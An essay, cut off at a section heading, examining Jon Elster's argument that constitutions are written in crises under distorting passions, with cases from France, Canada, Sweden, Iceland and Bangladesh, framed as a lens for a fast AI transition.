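# Constitution-Making in Crises, and What It Predicts for a Fast AI Transition

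## The two paradoxes of writing a constitution

Constitution-making is the drafting and adoption of a state's basic law, and most countries have done it in bad conditions. In early July 1789, Louis XVI brought more troops to the area around Versailles, where the assembly that would write France's constitution was meeting. The deputies asked him to send the soldiers away. He replied that he needed them to control Paris, and offered to move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons if it disliked having them so near. The deputies could not accept, because moving would have cost them their only threat, the Paris crowd. The crowd then took the Bastille, and the King agreed to withdraw the troops. The assembly finished the constitution in 1791.

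Jon Elster, a social scientist at Columbia University, retells the episode in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995). He knew of no book or article that tried to explain in general how constitutions come about, and his essay was a first attempt. He observed that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, and he drew from this two difficulties that he called paradoxes. They may apply well beyond constitutions. A fast AI transition would be a period of months or a few years in which AI speeds up technological change so much that many lasting decisions have to be made at about the same time. It might put other people in the position of those deputies.

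### Who makes a constitution

Elster uses "constitution" to mean a written document. Three features usually distinguish it from other law: people call it the constitution, it regulates fundamental matters such as the powers of parliament, and it is harder to amend than an ordinary statute. These features don't always occur together. New Zealand's parliament can change the constitution by ordinary legislation, while Israel has basic laws with special protection against amendment but no document called the constitution. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Constituent Assemblies* (2018), a collection by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, adds a test of sincerity. It holds that a genuine constitution limits the government, and so excludes the bodies that adopted Soviet-style constitutions.

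A constituent assembly is a body that writes or adopts a constitution. A "pure" assembly has no other task. The Federal Convention, for example, met in Philadelphia in 1787, wrote the US Constitution and disbanded. A "mixed" assembly also passes ordinary laws, as the French assembly of 1789 did.

Assemblies rarely create themselves. A convener decides that the assembly will meet, a selector chooses its members, and often a ratifier has to approve what it produces.

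| | Philadelphia, 1787 | France, 1789–91 | West Germany, 1948–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Continental Congress | Louis XVI | Western occupying powers |
| Selector | State legislatures | The three estates (clergy, nobility and commoners) | State legislatures |
| Ratifier | Specially elected state conventions | The King, who claimed a veto | The occupying powers, then the state legislatures |

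Upstream constraints are limits placed on an assembly before it starts to deliberate, and downstream constraints are limits that arise because someone else must ratify the result. In all three cases, the assembly ignored some of its instructions or talked its way out of them.

### What moves the drafters

Elster sorts the motives of drafters into reason, interest and passion, a scheme he takes from the French moralists.

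Reason here means impartial concern for the long-term public good or for the rights of individuals. Just after the fall of Communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers in Civic Forum, the leading opposition movement, wrote the electoral law for the constituent assembly. Majority voting would have let them sweep the seats, but they chose proportional voting so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have a place. "We were winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation," one of Havel's associates told Elster. People moved by reason can still disagree, because some fear tyranny most while others are more afraid of anarchy.

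Interest is the pursuit of advantage on any scale smaller than the whole community. It can be personal. Romania's 1991 constitution has an odd clause presuming that all property was lawfully acquired, and Elster thinks it likely that former Communists wanted it there to protect their gains. Interest can also belong to a group, as when the small American states held out for equal votes in the Senate, or to an institution. In 1814, after Napoleon's defeat, his senate drafted a constitution that gave the sitting senators strong powers and extravagant economic privileges. The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII could reject the draft. Elster finds that group interest generally matters more than personal interest.

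Passion means emotion, chiefly fear, anger, enthusiasm and pridefulness, an inflated belief in the worth of oneself or of a body one belongs to. On 16 May 1791 the members of the French assembly barred themselves from sitting in the first ordinary legislature. In the 1995 essay Elster classifies this vote as reason, because the members wanted to shield themselves from institutional interest. In a later paper, *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, he classifies it as enthusiasm. He quotes a biographer's remark that the members were "drunk with disinterestedness", and adds that vanity, malice and a wish to derail the revolution also motivated some of them. Both readings could be right, for different members. Still, if Elster can classify one vote in two ways under his own scheme, other people's classifications deserve some caution. The vote turned out badly. Elster and colleagues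 note that it filled the next legislature with inexperienced men whom the Jacobin clubs easily dominated.

Speeches are also poor evidence of motive, because self-interested drafters claim in public to care only about the common good. Large parties praise stable government and small parties praise broad representation, each thinking of its own seats. Elster does not conclude that all such talk is disguise, because nobody would gain by appealing to the public good if nobody ever cared about it. Drafters who disguise their interests may also have to accept less than they want. Some who wanted to keep the vote for the wealthy settled for a literacy test, which admitted poor people who could read and excluded rich people who could not.

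### The two paradoxes

Elster's first paradox is that the task of writing a constitution generally arises in "conditions that are likely to work against good constitution-making". A constitution is supposed to last indefinitely, so its framers ought to work in calm and argue impartially. In an ordinary legislature, trading votes may give every group some of what it most wants. Constitution-makers legislate mainly for future generations, who have no delegates and no votes to trade, so the framers have to look beyond their own interests. But people usually call for a new constitution in turbulent times, when emotions are strong and the parties can use troops, crowds and foreign allies, as well as arguments, to bargain.

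Elster's second paradox is that people are unlikely to have the will to make major constitutional changes without an impending crisis. He borrows an axiom from bargaining theory, that if it made no difference when people agreed, it would make no difference whether they agreed. Parties under no time pressure can keep holding out for better terms. He cites Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where constitution-making never got under way because nobody urgently needed it.

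These are claims about tendencies, so historical evidence can support or undermine them. They pose a difficulty because both seem to be true. If crises only made for bad drafting, a country could postpone the drafting, and if they only supplied the will to act, they would be useful.

### Peter sober and Peter drunk

The first paradox undercuts a familiar justification for constitutions, which is that a political community knows it will sometimes act rashly and so restrains itself in advance. Spinoza compared the fundamental laws of a kingdom with the orders of Ulysses, whose crew kept him bound to the mast however much he shouted; Elster quotes the passage in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). In 1871 the American politician John Potter Stockton described constitutions as "chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Elster takes a more everyday version from Holmes's *Precommitment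 and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), in which a constitution is a set of chains that Peter, when sober, puts on Peter when drunk. The chains are measures such as a second chamber, a veto that delays a law, and a slow procedure for amendment.

This works only if the people writing the constitution think more clearly than the people who will live under it. Elster objects that if countries write constitutions in times of crisis, it is far from obvious that the drafters are sober. The French drafters of 1791 "were not famous for their sobriety", and their text had neither a second chamber nor judicial review, so it did little to restrain an impassioned majority. Long-standing prejudice causes the same problem as sudden emotion. One might have wanted Bulgaria's 1991 constitution to protect the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority from the ethnic Bulgarian majority, but that majority controlled the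 drafting.

In the later paper, Elster regrets having helped to spread the image and reverses it. He says drafters behave more like Peter drunk legislating for Peter sober, which he calls closer to the truth but still inaccurate. He also distinguishes being sober from being public-spirited, since even a calm drafter can pursue his own interests.

### The argument in six steps

The same paper contains the fullest version of the argument. In outline:

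1. Countries usually write their constitutions during a crisis.
2. A crisis usually stirs up strong passions.
3. People in the grip of strong passions tend to form their beliefs less rationally.
4. Nothing short of strong passion can supply the political will that constitution-making needs.
5. Therefore the making of constitutions tends to be flawed.
6. Therefore constitutions tend to be flawed.

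Propositions 1 and 2 are only about constitution-making and passion occurring together. Proposition 3 covers several mechanisms, including wishful thinking and urgency. Elster uses "urgency" to mean an emotion-driven preference for acting now rather than later. This differs from an external deadline, and either can exist without the other.

The argument depends most on proposition 4. Major reforms usually hurt a few powerful, well-organised groups while helping many scattered people, and Elster thinks reason alone seldom overcomes the organised groups. This claim is stronger than his 1995 version of the second paradox, which relied heavily on the harm caused by delay. That harm can push calm negotiators to settle as well as angry ones. If it is enough, a country might find the will to reform without strong emotion, which proposition 4 rules out. Most crises bring both strong emotion and harmful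 delays, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which one led to reform.

*The Politics of Constitution-Making* (Tushnet 2023) describes constitution-making, in its most general form, as a bargain among groups that each see an advantage in a governing order that is stable at least for a time. On this account, the will to write a constitution could come from interest, where Elster attributes it to passion.

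Elster treats proposition 5 as a logical consequence of propositions 3 and 4 and offers no separate evidence for it. But he also calls the first five propositions strong tendencies with a few exceptions (Sweden made a new constitution in 1974 in entirely undramatic circumstances), and a conclusion drawn from two tendencies can be weaker than either of them. Suppose passion drives four out of five drafting processes and spoils the drafters' beliefs in four out of five of those. Passion then spoils the drafters' beliefs in 64 percent of all drafting processes, so the conclusion still holds in most cases.

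Proposition 6 holds up less well, and Elster himself calls it a weaker tendency than the others. A bad process can produce a decent constitution. On Elster's account, the Norwegians who wrote a constitution in 1814 were swayed by urgency and wishful thinking about their chances of independence, yet the text did not suffer, apart from its claim to independence. "Flawed" also means different things in the two conclusions. A flawed process rests on irrational beliefs, while a flawed constitution has unstable checks and balances or fails the test of impartiality, for instance through a narrow suffrage. Self-interest can produce such a constitution without passion.

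### A different puzzle, and a wider set of cases

An older puzzle in constitutional theory is how a people can authorise the act that creates its legal authorities. Emmanuel Sieyès, the leading theorist of the French assembly of 1789, held that the constituent power, a people's authority to make a constitution free of existing law, cannot have limits. Any body that tried to limit it would be judging its own case, because the constitution was about to regulate that body. Holmes asks the related question of how a founding convention can pre-empt the consent of people who come later.

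Those questions concern an assembly's right to make a constitution. Elster's paradoxes concern how a crisis affects the drafters' judgement and bargaining. An assembly can do well on one count and badly on the other. The Federal Convention was instructed to propose changes to the existing Articles of Confederation and wrote a new constitution instead, which made its authority doubtful, yet Elster finds some exceptionally fine rational discussion in the notes James Madison took there. The French assembly of 1848 had a mandate from universal male suffrage, but its constitutional committee worked in fear of the crowds in Paris.

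Elster drew his cases from Europe and North America. He said in 1995 that he knew too little about the history, culture and languages of other regions to interpret their experience with confidence, and his later paper also covers only Western countries. Other scholars have since studied more regions, and five of the nine chapters that follow the introduction to *Constituent Assemblies* deal with Latin America, Africa and Asia. Some of their findings fit his argument. For example, Mara Malagodi, as Elster and colleagues summarise her chapter, attributes the failure of assemblies in Pakistan and Nepal to delays and infighting that lasted until the opportunity to adopt a constitution had passed, much as the second paradox would suggest.

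Other research looks beyond the mood inside the assembly. In her *Book Review* of the collection, Ammann reports Hanna Lerner's conclusion that in deeply divided societies the outcome depends more on political factors outside the assembly, such as agreements reached before drafting begins, than on the assembly's own procedures. Gabriel Negretto disputes Elster's argument that interest tends to lead mixed assemblies, whose members also sit as legislators, to write constitutions that favour the legislature. He finds that in Latin America's presidential systems, whether the assembly is pure or mixed makes no difference to how the constitution divides power among the branches of government.

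## Why constitutions are written in crises and rarely in calm

France provides the longest run of evidence for Elster's proposition 1, that countries usually write their constitutions during a crisis. Elster examines fourteen French constitutions and new regimes between 1791 and 1958, and finds a war, a revolution, a coup or the threat of one behind most of them. The constitutions of 1802 and 1804, which Napoleon used to tighten his existing hold on power, fit least well. In 2014 a *Financial Times* editorial argued that slow growth, discredited parties and the presidential system itself had put the Fifth Republic, which dates from 1958, in danger. Elster thought these troubles were shallow compared with the earlier ones, but he did not rule out that they could become bad enough to make radical change irresistible.

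Proposition 4 is the stronger claim that only strong passion can supply the political will. The two claims need separate tests because people might write constitutions in crises for reasons that have little to do with emotion.

### What sets constitution-making off

In his 1995 essay Elster lists eight circumstances that lead countries to make constitutions.

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Social and economic crisis | United States 1787, France 1791 |
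| Revolution | France 1830, France and Germany 1848 |
| Regime collapse | Southern Europe in the mid-1970s, Eastern Europe in the early 1990s |
| Fear of regime collapse | Poland 1791, France 1958 |
| Defeat in war | Germany after both world wars, Italy and Japan after the second |
| Reconstruction after war | France 1946 |
| Creation of a new state | Poland and Czechoslovakia after the First World War |
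| Liberation from colonial rule | United States after 1776, many countries after 1945 |

The categories overlap. By 1919 Germany had lost a war, had a revolution and seen its monarchy collapse. Constitution-making can also cause a crisis. Elster points out that in France a financial crisis led to constitution-making, which then grew into a political revolution, so he treats the making of the 1791 constitution as a cause of the Revolution rather than its result.

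New states and former colonies are weaker evidence about political will than the other cases. A new state has no constitution of its own, so it usually has to write one whether or not anyone is angry or enthusiastic. Israel is an exception, because its politicians could not agree after 1948 that they needed one. A regime's collapse can create a similar need. Bulgaria's old constitution, for example, gave the Communist party the "leading role", which a democratic government could hardly have kept.

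New constitutions also come in waves. Elster counts at least seven since the late eighteenth century: the American, Polish and French constitutions of 1780 to 1791, the revolutions of 1848, the aftermath of each world war, the break-up of the British and French empires, the end of the southern European dictatorships in the 1970s, and the fall of Communism. In 1848 revolutions broke out in more than fifty states, counting the small German and Italian ones. Many of these states adopted constitutions, but victorious counter-revolutionaries often soon replaced them with their own.

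Elster attributes some of the clustering to coincidence. He sees no causal link between the American constitution of 1787 and the French and Polish ones of 1791, or among the nearly simultaneous collapses of the dictatorships in Portugal, Greece and Spain. In other waves, one event, such as a world war, affected many countries at once. Sometimes the crisis itself spread, as when the French revolution of 1848 turned an abstract possibility into a realistic option for Germans. Elster thinks the break-ups of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union did the same for Czechs and Slovaks in 1992. News from abroad can also change people's estimate of how firmly those in power will resist, which was the reasoning behind the American domino theory.

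The waves support proposition 1. Countries with very different constitutions rewrote them at the same time, and it is unlikely that the defects of all those constitutions became unbearable together by chance. But constitutions written in the same wave are not fully independent evidence. The couple of dozen that followed the fall of Communism resulted from one chain of collapses, so they should count for much less than the same number of unrelated cases.

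### The calm cases

In his later paper Elster sorts attempts at constitution-making by whether there was a crisis and whether they succeeded. The question mark is his.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Success | United States 1787, France 1789, many others | Sweden 1969/1974 |
| Failure | Iceland 2010? | Canada 1990, 1992 |

In 1987 Canada's prime minister and the ten provincial premiers agreed at Meech Lake on amendments meant to win Quebec's consent to the constitution of 1982. The amendments lapsed in June 1990 because two provincial legislatures had not approved them by the deadline. Voters rejected a broader package, the Charlottetown Accord, in a national referendum in October 1992. The political scientist Peter Russell, whom Elster quotes, argued that a country "must have a sense that its back is to the wall" before its leaders and people will accommodate their differences.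 According to Russell, no liberal democracy had ever achieved comprehensive constitutional change except in a cataclysm such as revolution, world war, civil war, the end of an empire or the threat of imminent break-up. He predicted in 1993 that his generation of Canadians would try again only in an actual crisis of national unity, not just to prevent one.

Canada came close to an actual crisis in October 1995, when Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by little more than one percentage point. No third package of constitutional reforms followed. This is evidence against the idea that a crisis reliably produces the will to reform, but it is consistent with Russell's view, since he said only that a crisis was necessary.

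Canada is also a weaker test than the table suggests. The Meech Lake package needed the approval of every provincial legislature, and a rule that strict could have defeated it even in a crisis. Both packages consisted of amendments, and Elster himself says partial amendments often pass without a crisis, so calm alone cannot explain why they failed.

Sweden is the main counterexample, and Elster calls it a strong one. The reform took almost two decades and the work of two parliamentary commissions. It abolished the upper house of parliament and produced an entirely new constitution in 1974. The process was so routine that one scholar preferred to call it "institutional change" rather than "constitutional change".

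Sweden is also evidence against proposition 4. Members of the upper house tended to oppose its abolition whatever their party, which makes them the kind of small, well-placed group that Elster thinks only passion can defeat. They lost anyway, and it did not take street protests to defeat them.

Elster wrote that he knew of no other wholly new constitution made in cold blood, but there are at least two candidates. Swiss voters approved a fully revised federal constitution in April 1999, more than thirty years after politicians first took up the idea, and Finland brought a new constitution into force in March 2000. The Swiss text mostly restated existing law and left the more contested reforms for separate votes, so it needed less political will than a change in who governs. Finland's constitution, which merged four constitutional acts into one, is a stronger candidate because it moved power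 from the president towards the cabinet and parliament, although earlier amendments had begun that shift.

Poland may be another country that wrote its constitution in calm. In his 1995 essay, Elster counted it among the stalled cases, but it adopted a constitution in 1997. Scheppele (2008), in *A Constitution Between Past and Future*, treats that constitution as the last product of the talks between Communists and opposition in the late 1980s. On her reading, it still belongs to that crisis, although it came eight years later. One could equally say that the Poles completed it once the crisis was over.

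*Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions* (Galligan and Versteeg, 2013) lists the circumstances of eighteen cases and records "no apparent transition" for only one, New Zealand's reforms of 1993. Galligan and Versteeg chose the cases for variety, so one in eighteen is not an estimate of how often calm reform happens. Even in New Zealand, the reformers were reacting against a prime minister who had shown little regard for the conventional limits on his power.

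Sweden, Switzerland and Finland had plenty of time and long habits of governing by consensus. Elster's point about holding out for better terms may apply less to parties that expect to deal with each other for decades, since each will soon need the others' cooperation on other issues. If so, calm constitution-making is possible, but mainly in countries where parties already cooperate and the need for it is lowest.

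### Iceland

In October 2008 Iceland's three main banks collapsed within days of each other. Protesters banged pots and pans outside parliament, and the government resigned in January 2009. One of the protesters' demands was a new constitution. Elster quotes a leading reformer who thought it natural for people whose country had crashed to check its legal foundations for hidden flaws.

In November 2010 Icelandic voters elected an assembly of 25 people to draft a new constitution. Only a little over a third of the electorate voted, and in January 2011 the Supreme Court annulled the election because of faults in how officials had run it. Parliament then appointed almost the same people to a constitutional council. They worked for about four months, posted drafts online for public comment, and unanimously approved a final text in July 2011. About half the electorate voted in an advisory referendum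 in October 2012, and about two-thirds of those voters wanted parliament to base a new constitution on the council's draft. Parliament ended its session in the spring of 2013 without a final vote on it. The election that April brought in a government of two parties that had little enthusiasm for the draft, and Iceland kept its 1944 constitution.

Elster suggests that the public outrage weakened as the economy recovered, which fits his view that anger typically fades quickly. The referendum fits this explanation less well, because four years after the crash a clear majority of those voting still wanted the new constitution, although half the electorate did not vote.

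Rural districts hold far more seats in Iceland's parliament than their population would justify, and the council's draft would have ended this. In the same paper, Elster says that parliament rejected the draft and that Icelanders widely see the rural advantage as driven by interest. "Rejected" is a little strong, since the bill never came to a final vote. But it is plausible that the draft failed because its broad support was cooling, while the politicians who stood to lose from it were still in parliament and only had to wait.

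Elster also doubts that the constitution had much to do with the crash. Icelandic banks had overstretched themselves, as banks had in many other countries where few people blamed the constitution. He thinks the crisis created an enormous urge to do something, and a new constitution was a way to act on it. Reformers may also have wanted to punish people, since they could expect a new constitution to remove some politicians and officials from office. So a crisis can motivate a reform that would have done little to prevent it.

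### Where the will comes from

Elster's best example for proposition 4 is the redrawing of the map of France in 1789. Many people recognised that the old provinces were inefficient, but one privileged group or another had blocked every reform. When the assembly debated a new division into *départements* that October, the deputy Clermont-Tonnerre argued that anarchy was "a frightening yet necessary passage" and that nobody could take uniform measures in calm times. Elster takes this as a case of passion overcoming interest. He argues similarly that the thirteen American colonies had such different interests that only anger at Britain made them act together in 1774.

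He also explains why the anger tends to come suddenly. Emotions like anger respond much more to events than to standing conditions. The colonists put up with Britain's restrictions on their trade for a long time, then rebelled over taxes that were mild by comparison. People can likewise live under a bad constitution for decades and do little about it until a stolen election or a broken promise of reform leads them to protest.

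Clermont-Tonnerre's remark can also be read another way. Anarchy stirs people up, but it also weakens the groups that used to block reform. By October 1789 the nobles and clergy had lost much of their power to obstruct, and reformers needed less passion to defeat them. In France passions rose while the opposition weakened, so we can't tell from this example which mattered more.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes a third way crises lead to new constitutions, through the ambition of the executive. In its model, a president or prime minister weighs the advantages of breaking constitutional limits against the disadvantages. A war or an economic shock makes limits designed for quieter times more burdensome, and it may also bring in a new leader with less respect for them. A leader who decides to break the limits can try to change the constitution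 by amendment or friendly interpretation. If that is too difficult, and nobody is likely to enforce the old text, the leader replaces it. On this account, crises produce new constitutions because the old ones obstruct rulers, and the public's emotions mainly affect whether anyone stops those rulers.

This is probably the better account of many authoritarian constitutions, and Elster's is probably better for Paris or Reykjavik. Proposition 1 holds under either account, and also when a new state simply needs a text, but Proposition 4 does not, because it is the claim that *only* passion is enough.

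### What counts as a crisis

Horowitz (2006), in *Constitution-Making*, agrees that constitutions almost always come out of crises, and adds that without a crisis constitution-making cannot even get onto the agenda. He thinks it is enough for a country's institutions to have proved illegitimate or ineffective, even without a cataclysm. Eastern Europe's institutions lacked legitimacy after 1989, those of the United States did not work after 1786, and Indonesia's failed on both counts after 1998. Scheppele's standard is even looser and includes moments of "political dishevelment". Russell's list of revolutions, wars and threatened break-ups is much stricter.

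Horowitz's definition of a crisis comes close to making proposition 1 true by definition, because people seldom set out to replace a constitution unless they think it illegitimate or ineffective. Even Sweden's reform might count as a crisis case, if the reformers thought that two chambers had stopped working well. If it does count, no case is left that could disprove the proposition.

Elster lists the American constitution of 1787 under social and economic crisis, but admits in a footnote that this is controversial because the American economy was prosperous. Many Americans nonetheless believed that the country was badly governed, with short-sighted state legislatures and a Congress too weak to restrain them. Elster holds that, for explaining what people did, it matters more that they held such beliefs than whether the beliefs were accurate. This is reasonable, since people act on what they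 believe. But it means that a historian has to find the beliefs in sources from before the drafting, because after 1787 supporters of the new constitution had a strong motive to describe the years before it as desperate.

Historians may also be more likely to call a period a crisis if it produced a constitution. Supporters of the Meech Lake package warned that Canada might break up if it failed. Russell calls this an apprehended crisis rather than an actual one, and Elster's table lists Canada under "no crisis". If the last two legislatures had approved the package, historians could easily have explained its success by the threat of imminent break-up, which is on Russell's own list. Canada's 1982 constitution, which did pass, came two years after Quebec's first referendum on sovereignty, and Elster describes its context as "somewhat more tense". Scheppele similarly thinks constitutional moments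 can look decisive only after the fact, because the drafters face too much uncertainty to feel decisive.

A researcher could avoid this problem by deciding what counts as a crisis before checking whether a constitution followed. They could list every war, coup, fallen government and sharp drop in output, then count how many were followed by a new constitution.

### How often a crisis produces a constitution

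Such a count would have to include the crises that produced no new constitution, which people who study constitutions rarely have reason to examine. To see how much this matters, suppose a researcher divides the histories of many countries into 1,000 periods.

| | Periods | Periods with a new constitution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Calm | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |

Of the 64 new constitutions, 60 (94 percent) come from crises. Elster's claim that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis is about this percentage. But only 60 of the 200 crises, or 30 percent, produce a constitution. This second figure is the relevant one for someone living through a crisis who wonders whether anything lasting will come of it, and for anyone using this record to forecast what a fast AI transition would produce.

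The figures for calm periods also fit two different explanations. If reformers made a serious attempt in only eight of the 800 calm periods, half of those attempts succeeded, and calm mostly keeps people from trying. If they made 80 attempts, only one in twenty succeeded, and calm mostly makes attempts fail. Elster's second paradox covers both possibilities. Canada is evidence that calm makes attempts fail, while the many countries where nobody has seriously proposed a new constitution for generations are evidence that it keeps people from trying.

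Data exist on how often one kind of upheaval, a change of regime, coincides with a new constitution. Elkins and colleagues tried to record every constitutional change in every independent state from 1789 to 2006, and found 792 new constitutional systems. They defined a regime transition as a shift of three or more points on the Polity scale, a widely used rating of how democratic a government is. A new constitution came within three years of about half of the transitions to democracy and about a third of the transitions to authoritarian rule. So the old constitution stays in force for the next few years about half the time or more. Colombia, for example, went through several transitions under a single constitution.

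In the other direction, about half of all constitutional replacements took effect within three years of a transition. That is far from "almost always", but it does not contradict Elster, because his triggers also include wars and economic crises that leave the type of regime unchanged. Some of the remaining half probably followed no recognisable crisis. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and the time of the study while its government remained authoritarian. The timing is also hard to interpret because the Polity score depends partly on how far institutions limit the executive, so a new constitution can itself be recorded as a transition.

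The counting rules may exaggerate the link between crises and new constitutions. Elkins and colleagues record an amendment when politicians follow the existing amendment procedure, and a replacement when they bypass it. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times by formal amendment, whereas Afghanistan's government made minor changes in 1990 and announced a new constitution. Reformers in calm times are more likely to follow the procedure, so a strict reading of the rule could leave a reform like Sweden's out of the count of new constitutions. Success is also hard to define. Galligan and Versteeg's list of constitutions includes "Iceland 2011", which never took effect.

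Negretto's *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2012) found that Latin American countries since 1978 were more likely to replace their constitutions where constitutional crises were frequent, and also where politicians could not get the changes they wanted by amendment. *A Constitution I Am Used To* (2025), a later study of the same region, notes that earlier work had also found regime change to be an important predictor. Blocked amendment matters for proposition 4 because politicians who cannot get a change through the normal procedure can look for another one without any strong emotion. The Comparative Constitutions Project, which publishes a chronology by Elkins and Ginsburg, now has data through 2025, so someone could repeat the 2007 counts with almost two more decades of cases.

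### Syria and Bangladesh

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024. By March 2025 the interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had signed a constitutional declaration for a five-year transition. It is an interim constitution, which governs while a permanent one is prepared. The regime's collapse produced a document quickly, but the declaration left the harder choices for later.

Bangladesh took the slower course and negotiated first. A mass uprising brought down Sheikh Hasina's government on 5 August 2024, and an interim government under Muhammad Yunus took office three days later. According to *Fundamental state reforms have made no progress*, in the newspaper Prothom Alo, Yunus's government set up six reform commissions that October, one of them on the constitution. Another commission then spent eight months discussing their proposals with more than thirty parties. The resulting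 July National Charter contained 84 proposals, 48 of them on the constitution. They included an upper house of parliament and a rule against the prime minister holding several posts at once. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), one of the country's largest parties, signed the charter but recorded its dissent on several points.

The interim government put the constitutional proposals to a referendum on 12 February 2026, the same day as the parliamentary election. The ballot question omitted the BNP's objections. About 68.8 percent voted yes, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *The Challenges and Imperatives of Constitutional Reform in Bangladesh*. The new members of parliament were supposed to take a second oath, as members of a Constitutional Reform Council, and finish the reform within 180 working days. But the BNP, which had won a commanding majority, argued that an unelected government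 could not create such a body by executive order or bind a future parliament. Its members took the parliamentary oath but refused the second one, and the council never formed.

On 13 July 2026 parliament set up a special committee of twelve, chaired by the home minister, to recommend amendments. The opposition declined the five places it was offered and walked out. Prothom Alo's *How constitution reform committee will work, what will happen to July Charter* describes one dispute, over how to allocate seats in the upper house. The charter would allocate them by each party's share of the national vote, while the BNP's manifesto would allocate them by each party's share of lower-house seats, so a party with a big majority in the lower house would also have one in the upper house.

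The change in who held power in February explains this better than fading anger does. Eighteen months after the uprising, more than two-thirds of those voting still backed the reforms, and the BNP says it wants reform too. But during the crisis no party knew how many seats it would have, whereas after February the BNP had a majority under the old rules and good reasons to like them. Its legal objection may be sincere, but it also serves the party's interest. In Iceland too, the reform reached a parliament whose members owed their seats to the old rules.

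The committee began work without a deadline. On 3 December 2026, bdnews24.com reported that the committee aimed to deliver its recommendations that month (*Parliamentary committee targets December for recommendations on constitutional changes*, 2026).

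## Fear, enthusiasm and threats in constituent assemblies

Elster's argument depends on crises affecting the drafters of a constitution as well as the decision to write one. He claims that crises stir up passions (proposition 2) and that passions make people's beliefs less rational (proposition 3). Elster reports that proposition 2 held almost everywhere in the processes he studied, though not for every drafter. At the Norwegian assembly of 1814, the members who favoured union with Sweden stayed calm while the majority exulted at the prospect of independence.

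### Fear, enthusiasm, anger and pridefulness

The word "fear" covers two states. Someone who takes an umbrella because he fears rain believes it may rain and would rather stay dry, but he can be calm. Elster calls this prudential fear. Someone who jumps back from a snake feels visceral fear, which can start before he has time to think. Only visceral fear is a passion in Elster's sense. If an assembly gives way to rioters because it has worked out that it can't defeat them, its fear is prudential, and propositions 2 and 3 don't apply.

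The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Elster identifies visceral fear by a reaction out of proportion to the danger and by irrational beliefs about it. The second sign makes proposition 3 harder to test, because a historian who infers a deputy's visceral fear from his irrational beliefs can't then use the case as evidence that visceral fear makes beliefs irrational. A fair test needs other evidence of the emotion, such as a private letter or a decision that the deputy soon reversed.

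The Federal Convention in Philadelphia is a good example of the difficulty. In 1786 and 1787, indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms in Shays' Rebellion. Elster thinks the eastern elites reacted with visceral fear of the people, and that this fear helps explain why the Convention met and why it created a Senate and a presidency to check popular representation. Thomas Jefferson complained at the time that the rebellion had impressed the Convention too much. But Elster admits that few historians share his view, and rich creditors also had calm reasons to want a stronger government.

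Enthusiasm, as Elster defines it, comes from the belief that people can achieve a public good or a moral value by acting, in spite of obstacles or organised opposition. Enthusiasts have unusual energy, need little food or sleep, and take risks more readily. Anger is a response to someone's actions and brings a desire to retaliate. Enthusiasm and anger both tend to fade quickly, as visceral fear does, although Elster says little is known about how quickly.

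Pridefulness lasts longer, and Elster suspects that it helps explain why the French deputies made their constitution of 1791 so hard to amend. Jeremy Bentham mocked them for it, writing that twelve hundred men had quarrelled for two and a half years and now expected 25 million people to be satisfied for ever with a text that did not fully satisfy any of the twelve hundred. Fear could explain the amendment clause equally well, since many deputies wanted to stop the Revolution from going further.

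### How emotion distorts belief

Wishful thinking means believing something because one wants it to be true. In January 1814 the Treaty of Kiel transferred Norway from Denmark to Sweden. Norwegian independence was plainly hopeless given European politics, but the enthusiasts in the Norwegian assembly refused to find out what the great powers thought. While Sweden's effective ruler, Bernadotte, was away fighting Napoleon, they elected a Danish prince as king and adopted what Elster calls the most liberal constitution in Europe.

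People also come to believe things because they fear them, which is odder, since the belief makes them unhappy as well as wrong. Elster knows of no convincing explanation for this, and it is difficult to prove in any given case. In Hungary in 1989, for example, people old enough to remember the Soviet invasion of 1956 tended to make more cautious demands than younger people did. The Soviets did not invade again, but the fear that they would may still have been reasonable.

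People who are angry or elated find it hard to imagine themselves calm, so they expect the feeling to last longer than it will. The economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap. A drafter in this state may write permanent rules on the assumption that the country's present mood will last.

Elster cites some laboratory evidence for these effects, a study by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner in which fear made people more pessimistic and less willing to take risks, while anger did the reverse. He guesses that enthusiasm works like anger, but concedes that outside a laboratory one probably can't tell whether an emotion has changed somebody's estimate of a risk or only their willingness to take it. This matters because a drafter who knowingly takes a gamble isn't being irrational, so some of what Elster counts as evidence for proposition 3 may only show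 that the drafters were brave.

### The Great Fear

The summer of 1789 in France is the best case for testing this, because so many participants left letters and diaries. *The Two Great Fears of 1789* (Elster 2010) relies on the historian Georges Lefebvre for events in the countryside and on Patrick Kessel for events in the assembly.

The harvest of 1788 had been bad, and by the following spring hungry bands were roaming the countryside. The King's call for a meeting of the three estates, the Estates-General, which later became the constituent assembly, gave peasants hope of relief from feudal dues and the church tithe. Unrest died down at the end of May. But the estates spent six weeks arguing over how to verify their members' credentials, and many peasants concluded that the nobles and clergy were sabotaging the King's reforms.

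In the second half of July a false rumour spread that aristocrats had hired brigands to cut the corn before it was ripe. Church bells carried the alarm from village to village. People who doubted the story kept quiet in case their neighbours suspected them of being in the plot, and people who had fled exaggerated the danger to avoid looking like cowards. Many peasants turned on their lords, looting castles, refusing to pay the tithe and burning the charters that recorded the dues they owed. In a count by the historian John Markoff, 53 percent of the incidents against lords involved damage to property and 3 percent involved violence against people, but the killings were gruesome enough to dominate what contemporaries heard.

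This is strong evidence that fear can produce and spread false beliefs, but it comes from villagers, and constitution-makers may differ from them. Markoff found signs that panics were less common where more people could read and where people lived close together, perhaps because a sceptical neighbour or a document could stop a rumour. The deputies at Versailles could all read, and each had about a thousand colleagues to consult.

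### The night of 4 August 1789

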